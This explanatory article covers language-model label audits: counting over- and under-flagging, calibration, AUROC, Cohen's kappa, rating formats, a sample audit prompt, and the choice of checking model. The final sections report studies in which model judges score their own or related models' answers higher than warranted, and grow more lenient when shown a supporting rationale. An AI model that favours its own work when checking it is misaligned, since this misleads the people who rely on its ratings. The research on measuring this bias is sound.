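# Using a language model to check annotation labels: self-rated confidence compared with human coders

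## What a label audit is and how its errors are counted

Text annotation means labeling texts so that researchers can count and compare them. A political scientist may want to know how many bills before a legislature concern health, or how often speakers in a debate appeal to fear. Each label is a category or a score, and a codebook defines the labels and explains when each one applies. People once did nearly all of this work by hand, but in the last few years researchers have given much of it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers then use a model again for a label audit, in which it checks the finished labels and estimates how likely each one is to be right.

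To have a model apply a codebook, the researcher puts it in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives along with the text. The prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) consisted of a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the data, definitions of the categories, rules for applying them, the exact wording of the labels and an instruction to reason step by step. A script sends the prompt once for each text or batch of texts and collects the labels.

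The codebook can put an item in a category that a newcomer would not expect. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had models sort the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics. The models often put bills about abortion under health, whereas the codebook places them under civil rights. Health is a reasonable answer, but it counts as an error in an audit because the codebook is the standard for correct labels.

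Language models can label far more text than people can check. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a small OpenAI model sorted 278,790 conversations about proposed changes to software. Checking them at one minute each would take a person about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on 383 comments. Such a sample gives a fair estimate of how often the model is right overall, but it cannot show which of the remaining labels are wrong. An audit produces a judgement on every label, so human reviewers can start with the doubtful ones.

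A second pass may catch errors from the first because the model has a narrower question to answer. Instead of choosing a category for the text, it judges whether one particular label fits. The researcher can also add warnings about mistakes already seen. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 3,149 emails and six codes. In a second call, the model re-read each email that had received a code, along with the reason given for the code, and confirmed or overturned the decision. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the checking model could also replace a label. In an audit in the narrow sense, the model only gives an audit rating, which is its stated judgement of how likely the label is to be correct. A low rating, or a plain verdict of "incorrect", flags the label, but the label stands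 until somebody decides otherwise.

### Confidence, audit ratings and repeat labels

Papers use "model confidence" loosely, and the phrase can cover signals that researchers collect in quite different ways.

A model can state its confidence in the same answer as the label. The model in the code review study gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 with every label, but 96.4% of the conversations scored 8 or higher, so the scores are of little use for ranking them. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a survey of software engineering research, the model recorded a label, supporting evidence, a rationale and a confidence judgement for each paper.

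An audit rating comes from a separate call, made after the label is fixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt of this form, though for multiple-choice questions rather than labels. The model receives the question, the options and its own previous answer, and picks one of ten classes of likelihood, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because the form doesn't require the answer to be the model's own, a model can also rate a label that another model or a person assigned.

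To label an item again, the researcher runs the original prompt a second time, without asking about confidence, and checks whether the model gives the same label. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with four models and a codebook of 72 items for teachers' messages. The two runs matched exactly on between 71.1% and 99.2% of messages, depending on the model. These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, because a model that misreads a rule in the codebook may well misread it the same way on every run.

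In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) collected all of these signals on the same 100 trivia questions and concluded that they are not interchangeable. One of their two models gave nine wrong answers and repeated four of them in all three repeat runs, so a check by repetition would have passed those four. Trivia questions have firmer answers than most codebooks do, so the numbers should not be applied to labelling, but the distinction between the signals still applies.

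### Counting the errors of a check

Suppose that a model has labelled 1,000 texts. Human coders using the same codebook have read all 1,000 and agreed on a reference label for each, which counts as correct in the test. The model's label matches the reference label for 900 texts and differs for the other 100. A checker, the model that carries out the audit, then rates the model's 1,000 labels without access to the reference labels and flags 215.

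| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct labels | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All labels | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The checker makes two kinds of error here. It flags 135 labels that the human coders judge correct, which is over-flagging, and it passes 20 that they judge wrong, which is under-flagging. Three ratios describe its performance:

- Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
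- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels that it flags: 135 of 900, or 15%.
- Flag precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong: 80 of 215, or about 37%.

A reviewer who opens the 215 flagged labels will therefore find 80 real errors, or about three for every five false alarms. A random sample of 215 labels would contain only about 21 or 22 errors. Of the 785 labels that the checker passes, 20 (2.5%) are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole set.

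A common finding is that such checks are conservative, meaning that they wrongly flag more labels than they wrongly pass. The checker in the example is very conservative by count, with 135 over-flags and 20 under-flags. By rate it is not conservative, since it errs on 15% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. The counts and rates differ in this way because there are nine times as many correct labels as wrong ones. A claim that a check is conservative therefore means little unless it specifies whether it compares counts or rates.

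"Sensitivity" can have a different meaning in the literature. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of correct answers that a judging model accepts, which would be 85% in the table above. Its "false-positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the model accepts, here 20%. These rates give the same information as the table but count the labels that pass the audit.

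### Calibration and discrimination

The table records only whether the checker flagged a label. Most flags come from a numerical rating that fell below a threshold the researcher chose. These ratings can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and measured accuracy. When a well-calibrated checker gives labels a confidence of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Discrimination is how well the ratings rank correct labels above wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you draw one correct and one wrong item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher rating, the AUROC is the probability that you win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the correct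 item always has the higher rating.

Suppose a checker rates ten labels, nine of them correct, and gives each correct label 60% and the wrong one 0%. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But the average rating is 54% and 90% of the labels are correct, so the ratings are much too low overall. The expected calibration error is a standard measure of this kind of fault. It is the average gap between mean rating and accuracy across groups of items with similar ratings, weighted by group size. Here the nine labels at 60% have a gap of 40 points and the one at 0% has no gap, so the error is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36 points.

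With such ratings, the threshold determines which labels get flagged. If the researcher flags everything below 50%, the checker flags only the wrong label. If the researcher flags everything below 80%, which may seem a natural reading of "doubtful", the checker flags all ten, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 100% even though the ratings haven't changed. Some over-flagging may therefore result from the choice of threshold.

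A checker can also be well calibrated without helping to find errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a checker that gave all 1,000 labels in the running example a 90% chance of being correct would have a calibration error of zero, but its ratings would be useless for finding the 100 wrong ones.

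Real ratings can come fairly close to the ten-label case. When one of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested rated its own finished answers, the average rating was about 78% and the accuracy about 91%, but the AUROC was 0.92, so the ratings were too low on average but still ranked the answers well. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) similarly warned in *Calibration* that medical risk scores can separate patients well and yet be too high for all of them. They described how to correct the general level of a score with data from the new setting. Such a shift can't fix a bad ranking, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the order.

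A reviewer who starts with the lowest rating and works upwards needs only the order of the ratings. Calibration is needed when somebody wants to read the ratings as probabilities, for instance to estimate how many errors the whole set contains. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a system is in use, but this seems doubtful for audits, at least those meant to guide reviewers.

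### Cohen's kappa

Many studies summarize the agreement between two raters in a single figure. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which they agree. In the running example, the checker and the human coders agree on 80 wrong labels and 765 correct ones, or 84.5% of the 1,000 labels. A checker that never flagged anything would score higher, at 90%, because it would agree with the coders on all 900 correct labels.

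Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected by chance if each rater handed out verdicts at random, but in their usual proportions:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The checker flags 21.5% of the labels, and the coders judge 10% of all labels wrong. By chance, both would call 0.215 × 0.10 = 0.0215 of the labels wrong and 0.785 × 0.90 = 0.7065 of them correct. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.728. Observed agreement is 0.845, so kappa is (0.845 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.43. For the checker that never flags a label, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means agreement worse than chance.

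The correction for chance agreement is large here because wrong labels are rare. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians class 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% of the recordings, almost the same rate as the checker and the coders. But one obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 0.52 and kappa is 0.69.

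Kappa also treats both over-flags and under-flags as disagreements, so it cannot show whether a check is conservative. Researchers use it to compare two human coders' labels for the same texts, a model's labels with the reference labels, or, as here, a checker's verdicts on labels with human verdicts. A kappa from one of these comparisons does not directly measure agreement in another.

### What "correct" means

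Every figure above depends on reference labels made by people. Nakamura and colleagues note that when a model's label differs from a human one, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow both readings. When coders disagree with each other, no checker can match all of them.

Agreement among human coders does not show that their labels are correct, either. Liu and colleagues had an education researcher compare sets of labels without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. For some codes on which the human coders agreed fairly well, this expert sided more often with the models. For example, when only one of the two sets contained the code for planning an entire lesson, the expert endorsed it in 56% of cases if a model had applied it and in 32% if a person had. Another expert might have sided with the coders, but the result shows that a consensus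 can be open to challenge.

Mistakes in the reference make a checker look worse or better than it is. Suppose that 30 of the 135 over-flags in the running example were real errors that the human coders had missed. The set would then contain 130 wrong labels, of which the checker flagged 110. With the same ratings, its sensitivity would rise from 80% to 85%, its false-alarm rate would fall from 15% to 12%, and its flag precision would rise from 37% to 51%. Wrong labels that both the coders and the checker accepted would make the checker look better than it is, because they are counted among the 765 correctly passed labels.

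## Asking for the rating: scale, wording and what the model is shown

A researcher can ask the model for an audit rating as a number, a phrase such as "fairly likely", or a yes or no. The researcher can also have the model write a critique of the label before it decides. These methods work with any chatbot. Another option is to ignore the written answer and use the probability that the model gave to the word "true", but this requires access that many companies do not sell.

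### A number from 0 to 100

A stated number is the easiest rating to collect because the model writes it as ordinary text, which a script can read. Researchers already use such numbers in annotation work. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a model sorts news articles by political leaning and states the probability that each label is right. One prompt in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes an earlier label and instructs the model to return only a number between 0 and 1.

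*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, was better calibrated on three sets of factual questions when it stated its confidence as a number than when its confidence was estimated from token probabilities. Asking had seemed crude, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next, and those probabilities seemed the natural measure of its confidence. Many companies hid the token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten answers to each question and counting how often the most common one came up. The expected calibration error of these estimates was 14.0 points on trivia, 25.6 on science exam questions and 45.1 on questions about common misconceptions. For stated numbers it was 6.8, 23.4 and 38.9. When the model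 listed four guesses with a probability for each, the error fell to 5.4, 6.5 and 20.3.

In those tests the model gave its answer and its confidence together. Tian and colleagues also had the model answer first and rate its answer in a second message, which is closer to an audit. The errors were then 13.1, 34.0 and 43.1 points, so most of the advantage over sampling was gone, and on the science questions the stated confidence was worse than sampling. When the model listed four guesses first, the errors fell to 5.0, 13.0 and 27.0 points. An auditor could similarly have the model name the rival labels before it rates the one in question. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) goes further and keeps the model's probability for every category.

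Newer models still use only a small part of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected confidence ratings from six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the scale's 101 values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, on 42% of the questions.

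This bunching limits where a researcher can set the threshold. Suppose the checker in the running example rated 420 of its 1,000 labels at exactly 95. If the researcher flags only labels rated below 95, all 420 pass. Flagging those rated 95 as well sends reviewers 420 more labels, and the researcher can't use the ratings to choose among them.

A somewhat coarser scale seems to help a little. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers the ratings captured, as a ratio from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Moving from the usual scale to one from 0 to 20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. Raising the lowest permitted value to 60 did not spread the ratings out; they still clustered near 100, and the ratio for GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69. The models were rating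 their own answers to questions with firm solutions, so a scale from 0 to 20 is a sensible default for an audit but not a proven one.

Reviewers can still use bunched ratings to find labelling errors. In *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, Circo (2026) had the small model GPT-5 nano read 500 short hospital notes and code the injured body part, with the rules of the official coding manual in the prompt. About 86% of the codes were correct. The model stated a confidence above 0.8 for 371 notes, and Circo's accuracy figures imply that about 18 of those codes were wrong. The other 129 notes contained about 48 errors, an error rate of about 37%. A reviewer who read only those 129 notes would have found nearly three quarters of all the errors.

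### Verbal levels

Instead of giving a number, the model can choose from a list of phrases, such as the ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" described earlier. This also works with any model. To read the phrases as probabilities, though, somebody has to assign a probability to each one.

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of assigning probabilities to phrases such as "likely". They first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them. They then used the model's accuracy when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4 on the science questions, the calibration error was 14.8 points with the survey's values and 2.8 with the measured ones. So a model may use "likely" consistently, but for a different probability than people do. Overall, the researchers found that numbers worked as well as words or better.

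Confidence ratings also cluster when models give them in words. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), several models labelled descriptions of laboratory tests and rated their confidence, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 20B ever used "medium". The high and low ratings were still informative. At most 10% of the high-confidence labels in one task disagreed with the reference, and every model gave low confidence to the one item that the human expert had marked as impossible to define.

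The model can instead hedge in its own words ("I believe", "possibly"), and a second program converts the hedges into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with stated numbers on short factual questions. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hedge if unsure, its hedges separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82, while its stated numbers scored 0.49, which is no better than chance. For GPT-5, hedges scored 0.53 and stated numbers 0.72. A format that works for one model can evidently fail for another from the same year, so tests on one model aren't a sound basis for choosing a format for another.

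### Yes, no or uncertain

The simplest option is to ask the model for a verdict on whether the label is correct. A verdict needs no threshold, which is convenient at first. But if the model flags too many labels, the researcher has no cut-off to lower and has to reword the question and run the audit again. A verdict also doesn't rank the flagged labels.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets whose labels are translations of English sentences into formal logic. Human reviewers found about 42% of the translations wrong in each dataset. The models checking the labels could answer "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" covered both doubt and sentences with more than one defensible reading. The researchers argued that a model limited to "yes" and "no" would have to reject a legitimate reading or treat one reading as the only right one.

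The third answer, "?", was useful for sorting. Whenever a model answered "no" or "?", it also proposed a new translation. On average over three models and three datasets, the final translation was correct for 93% of the items with a "yes", 51% of those with a "no" and 28% of those with a "?". The figure for "?" is low partly because an ambiguous sentence has several defensible translations and the reference contains only one. Even so, the "?" items most needed human review, and Brunello and colleagues put them ahead of the "no" items in the review queue.

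How freely the model may answer "uncertain" also matters. Brunello and colleagues tried a cautious prompt that told the model to answer "?" if there was any doubt. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of their three models, this prompt sorted the errors significantly worse than a neutral one. It is probably better to define what "uncertain" covers and have the model say whether the text lacks information or the codebook permits two labels. Reviewers need more information to settle the first kind of case and a new rule to settle the second.

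### The probability of the word "true"

A model may answer "yes" when "no" was almost as probable, which can be seen in the token probabilities but not in the written answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used these probabilities to build a rating called P(True). They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability of "(A)" as the next token. This score is continuous, so it avoids the clustering at 95 and 100 that occurs when models state their confidence as a number.

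When asked whether a proposed answer was true, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on answers from existing multiple-choice tests, except near the two ends of the scale. It did worse on its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave that an answer was true, was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples improved calibration but helped less with ranking right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them helped considerably with short answers. When one option of a multiple-choice question was replaced with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely, even after seeing examples, which matters for any audit that offers a similar option.

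P(True) requires the token probabilities, which are available to anyone who runs an open model but are often withheld by companies that sell access to one. Without them, a researcher can ask for the verdict many times and count the answers. Tian and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, and the result was less well calibrated than a stated number on all three sets of questions.

P(True) also works less well on newer models, at least for factual questions. Tao and colleagues tested it on two large open models from 2025. For GPT-OSS 120B, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on three sets of questions, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for stated numbers. For Qwen3 235B, it was between 0.54 and 0.66, about the same as for stated numbers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning usually determines whether the model then writes "true", so the probability of that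 word is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

If each label is a single token, the probability the model gives that token can also serve as a confidence score. In Circo's test, for example, the model gave 88, the code for "mouth", a probability of 0.999 for one note. The probability was above 0.9 for 434 of the 500 notes, but only 92% of those codes were correct. The token probabilities overstated accuracy more than the model's stated confidence did, as Circo concluded, but they ranked the doubtful cases at least as well. The 66 notes with the lowest token probabilities contained about 31 errors, while the 79 notes with the lowest stated confidence contained about 30.

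### A critique that ends in a verdict

The researcher can also ask the model to give the relevant rule, the evidence in the text and the case for another label before it judges the label, and then use only the final verdict or rating as the score. Dunivin and colleagues did this in the second call they used on their emails. This method works with any model and gives the reviewer a written reason, but it costs more because the model writes a paragraph or more for every label.

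It is unclear whether reasoning first improves a model's ratings. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 hedged more accurately after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning than after none. Brunello and colleagues compared a short neutral prompt with one that asked for a thorough analysis of strengths and weaknesses before the verdict, and found no clear difference in the results. A checklist of four separate properties did worse than the prompts with worked examples. But they used Gemma in a mode that reasons at length before every answer, so even the short prompt led to some critique. Asking such models for more analysis may only duplicate what they already do.

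A critique may also miss omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in written arguments about moral scenarios and asked people and models to find them. People noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the places where the argument skipped a necessary step. Models were also weakest at finding skipped steps. Wrong labels often result from a similar omission, when the annotator overlooks an exception in the codebook. This is a reason to ask the checker to name the deciding rule instead of asking for general criticism.

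### Five measures on the same labels

*LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these signals on real annotation tasks from computational social science (CSS). GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Flan-UL2 each labelled texts for stance, political ideology and the framing of news about gun violence. The models are old and were right on only about 58% to 77% of the texts, but the study is still useful because it measures what a reviewer cares about.

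Two of the five measures were self-reports of confidence, one a number from 0 to 100 and the other a choice among no, low, medium, high and absolute confidence. The other three came from token probabilities. The first was the probability of the chosen label, and the second was the gap between the log probabilities of the two most probable labels. (A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a gap of 2 means that the first label was about seven times as probable as the second.) The third combined several models by adding up the gaps of the models that chose the same label. For example, if two models choose "against" with gaps of 2.0 and 1.5 and a third chooses "in favour" with a gap of 3.0, then "against" scores 3.5, because the third model's gap is not subtracted.

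To compare the measures, Farr and colleagues sorted the labels from least to most confident and imagined a person reviewing them in that order. They plotted the share of all errors found against the share of labels reviewed and took the area under the curve. In random order, a reviewer finds 20% of the errors in the first 20% of the labels, so the curve is a diagonal with an area of 50 out of 100. A good measure puts errors early in the order, so its curve rises steeply at first. In the running example, a reviewer who went through the 215 flagged labels in random order and then through the rest would get an area of about 79.

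This area is related to the AUROC but is not the same number. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

area = e/2 + (1 − e) × AUROC

with the area written as a fraction of 1. Even a perfect ranking therefore stays below 100, because the reviewer needs time to get through the errors themselves. With GPT-4o's error rates the ceiling was between 81 and 89, depending on the task.

These are the areas, averaged over the three tasks:

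| Measure | GPT-4o | Flan-UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated level | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Stated number | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 55.0 |
| Probability of the label | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Gap between the top two labels | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Combined gap of several models | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 66.8 |

GPT-4o's stated numbers scored 66 on stance, 65 on ideology and 59 on framing. By the formula above, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71, 0.73 and 0.63, which is useful but modest. The other two models' stated numbers scored between 46 and 55, making them about as useful as drawing labels at random for review. The gap in probability between the top two labels worked for all three models. It probably did better than the chosen label's probability alone because GPT-4o sometimes spread its probability over many tokens even on easy items. That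 lowers the chosen label's probability but does not necessarily narrow its lead over the runner-up.

The combined score was the best on average. With Flan-UL2's stance labels, the least confident fifth contained about half of all the errors. But on ideology the combined score was 54 for Flan-UL2 and 58 for Llama, below the 60 and 63 from each model's own gap. It also requires several models, all with visible token probabilities. For a researcher limited to a commercial chatbot, the practical finding was that self-reports carried some information if the model was good enough. The newer results from Circo fit this.

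### What to show the model

The codebook belongs in the prompt. Without it, the checker can judge only whether a label is reasonable in general, so it would accept the health label that the models gave to the bills about abortion. *Beyond Hard Labels* cites recent evidence that models can depart from a codebook's definitions while their labels still look plausible. A clear codebook also helps. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, clarifying an underspecified codebook reduced disagreement among human coders and among the more capable models.

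The checker also has to see the proposed label, or it is just labelling the text again. Brunello and colleagues tested whether a wrong label would mislead the models by having them judge the dataset's own translation in one condition, and in the other discard it, write a new one and judge that. Judging the existing label worked better. With Gemma and the best prompt for each condition, a reviewer had to go through 17% of the first logic dataset to bring it to 90% accuracy when the model had judged the existing labels, and 23% when it had written new ones. The prompt can leave out where the label came from. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), models rated their own translations in a separate prompt that did not identify the work as theirs, because of concern that knowing this would bias the ratings.

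The hardest decision is whether to show the checker the first model's rationale. The rationale may point to evidence that the checker would overlook, but it also argues for one side. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a short explanation supporting the answer. Adding the explanation lowered the share of wrong answers the models rejected from 42% to 30%, and the share of correct answers they rejected from 23% to 13%. Empty filler presented as an explanation did not have this effect. The explanations made the models more likely to accept any answer, but on average no better or worse at telling right from wrong. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more of the wrong answers when shown an explanation.

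Cai and colleagues put the shift at about 0.39 standard deviations, on a scale where a judge accepts every answer that looks better than some cut-off. If a rationale moved the checker's cut-off by that much in the running example, it would flag about 69 correct labels instead of 135, and about 67 wrong ones instead of 80. Reviewers would have 136 labels to read instead of 215, but 33 errors would go unflagged instead of 20. Some researchers might accept that trade, but with numerical ratings they could get much the same result by moving the threshold, and they could move it back later. Warnings in the prompt gave only limited protection, so it seems safer to leave the rationale out of the rating call.

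The rationale can still be useful elsewhere. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right (2026)*, which concerns the coding of classroom talk, reports that rationales for correct labels more often cited evidence in the text, while those for wrong labels more often contained speculation. A separate program could detect this difference, but the difference seems to shrink as models become more fluent, so it may not last.

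### A complete audit prompt

The following prompt applies these points to an invented task, in which a model has sorted messages from residents to a city council.

```
You are checking labels on messages from residents to a city
council. Judge each label by the codebook below, even where you
would have drawn up the categories differently.

CODEBOOK
Each message has one label, for its main request.
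REPAIR: asks the city to fix something that is broken.
NEW SERVICE: asks for something the city does not now provide.
INFORMATION: asks a question and wants no other action.
COMPLAINT: objects to the conduct of city staff.
OTHER: fits none of the above.
Rule 1. If a message contains a complaint and a request for a
repair, the label is REPAIR.
Rule 2. If the city has removed something, a request to bring it
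back is NEW SERVICE.

MESSAGE
The city took away the bench at the Mill Lane bus stop in March.
Please put it back. My mother can't stand for long.

LABEL TO CHECK
REPAIR

TASK
1. Name the definition or rule that decides this case, and quote
   the words in the message that it applies to.
2. Name the other label that fits best.
3. How likely is it that trained coders who follow this codebook
   would choose the label to check? Give a whole number from 0
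   (certainly not) to 20 (certainly), where 10 is an even chance.
4. Write CLEAR if the codebook and the message determine the label.
   Write RULE GAP if the codebook allows two labels, or MISSING
   INFORMATION if the message does not contain enough information
   to choose a label.

Answer in four lines that begin Reason, Alternative, Rating and
Status.
```

The label is wrong, because Rule 2 makes this a request for a new service. Step 1 directs the checker to that rule, and in step 2 the checker considers another label before giving a rating. Step 4 keeps "uncertain" separate from the rating, so the researcher still gets a number for every label. The prompt contains no rationale for the label and does not identify who assigned it.

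If the question in step 3 were "How well does this label describe the message?", a model could easily give REPAIR a high rating, since the resident does want the city to put something right, and the error would go unnoticed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows how much the choice of question can matter. Three models rated explanations of why a request had failed, to find the ones that would help the person succeed next time. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They may have been right about the reasons, but these ratings did little to identify the helpful explanations, with an AUROC of at most 0.62. When the models were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the AUROC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B.

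A line asking for caution has a different effect. Suppose the original prompt produced the 215 flags of the running example, by flagging every label rated 12 or lower, and that another 90 correct labels and 6 wrong ones were rated 13 or 14. The researcher then adds "If you have any doubt, give a low rating", and every rating falls by two points. With the threshold still at 12, the checker now flags 311 labels. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 15% to 25% and flag precision drops from 37% to 28%. The added line gives the model no new information about the labels, and lowering the threshold to 10 would restore the original 215 flags. With a plain yes or no, the researcher would have no threshold to lower. Real ratings are unlikely to all fall by the same amount, so the order of the labels might change too.

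## Choosing the rater: the same model, another model or several

A researcher can send the audit prompt above to the model that assigned the labels or to a different one. The same model can rate the label in reply to a second message in the same conversation, or in a new call that includes the codebook, the text and the label but not the earlier exchange. The researcher can also have several models label or rate each text and use their level of agreement as the score.

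The choice between the same model, another model and several models mainly affects which wrong labels go undetected. Almost any second check can catch a slip, such as overlooking one sentence in a long message, because the slip is unlikely to happen twice. If a model misreads a rule in the codebook, it tends to repeat the error whenever it applies that rule, and other models may make the same error.

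### The same conversation or a fresh call

A model is less likely to change its earlier answer when it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then choose again after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers replaced it with "xx". When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

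An audit has to show the model the label, but the label can appear either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in each position and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without long reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own turn. At that average, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from about 28 in its own turn.

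The gap may be smaller in an audit, because an auditor asks for a check, whereas Tsui's models just continued writing. Even adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training data with few examples of self-correction. Reasoning models are trained on many such examples, so they probably have less of this problem. A fresh call avoids it. It also leaves out any reasons the model gave for its label, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest that seeing those reasons would make the checker more lenient.

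A fresh call helps much less with errors that the model actually makes. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes in mathematics and factual writing as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the gain from a check as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the running example, accuracy is 90% for the whole set and 97.5% for the passed labels, so the gain is 7.5 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of related models, and largest when they checked those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more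 likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models.

One likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they answer. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, so a second check by the same model added little. The gains were also highest in mathematics and logic, where a checker can go through a solution step by step. Few labelling tasks allow this, so an audit will probably gain less, whichever model does the checking.

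### Does a model favour its own labels?

A model may approve its own wrong label because it would make the same mistake again, or because it favours its own work. Researchers call the second tendency self-preference or self-bias, and have mostly studied it on free text. It is hard to measure there because a model that scores its own answers highest may have written the best ones.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated bias from quality by using human ratings as a reference. They fitted a regression of this form:

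judge's score = judge's general level + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + adjustment for the criterion

The self-bias term applies only when the judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores an answer from a related model. A judge that scores every answer leniently has a higher general level, but its self-bias term does not change. In one of their simulated examples, the slope is 0.8, the self-bias is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

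In the real test, nine models each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on six criteria, such as completeness and logical correctness, and the same nine models also judged the answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, so replacing one GPT model with another would not necessarily remove the bias.

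The effects were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to a 0.02 difference between two models' average scores, when most averages lay between 0.90 and 1. A difference that size can reverse the ranking of two good models, but in an audit it would matter only for labels close to the threshold. But the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger bias on logical correctness, the criterion closest to what an audit checks.

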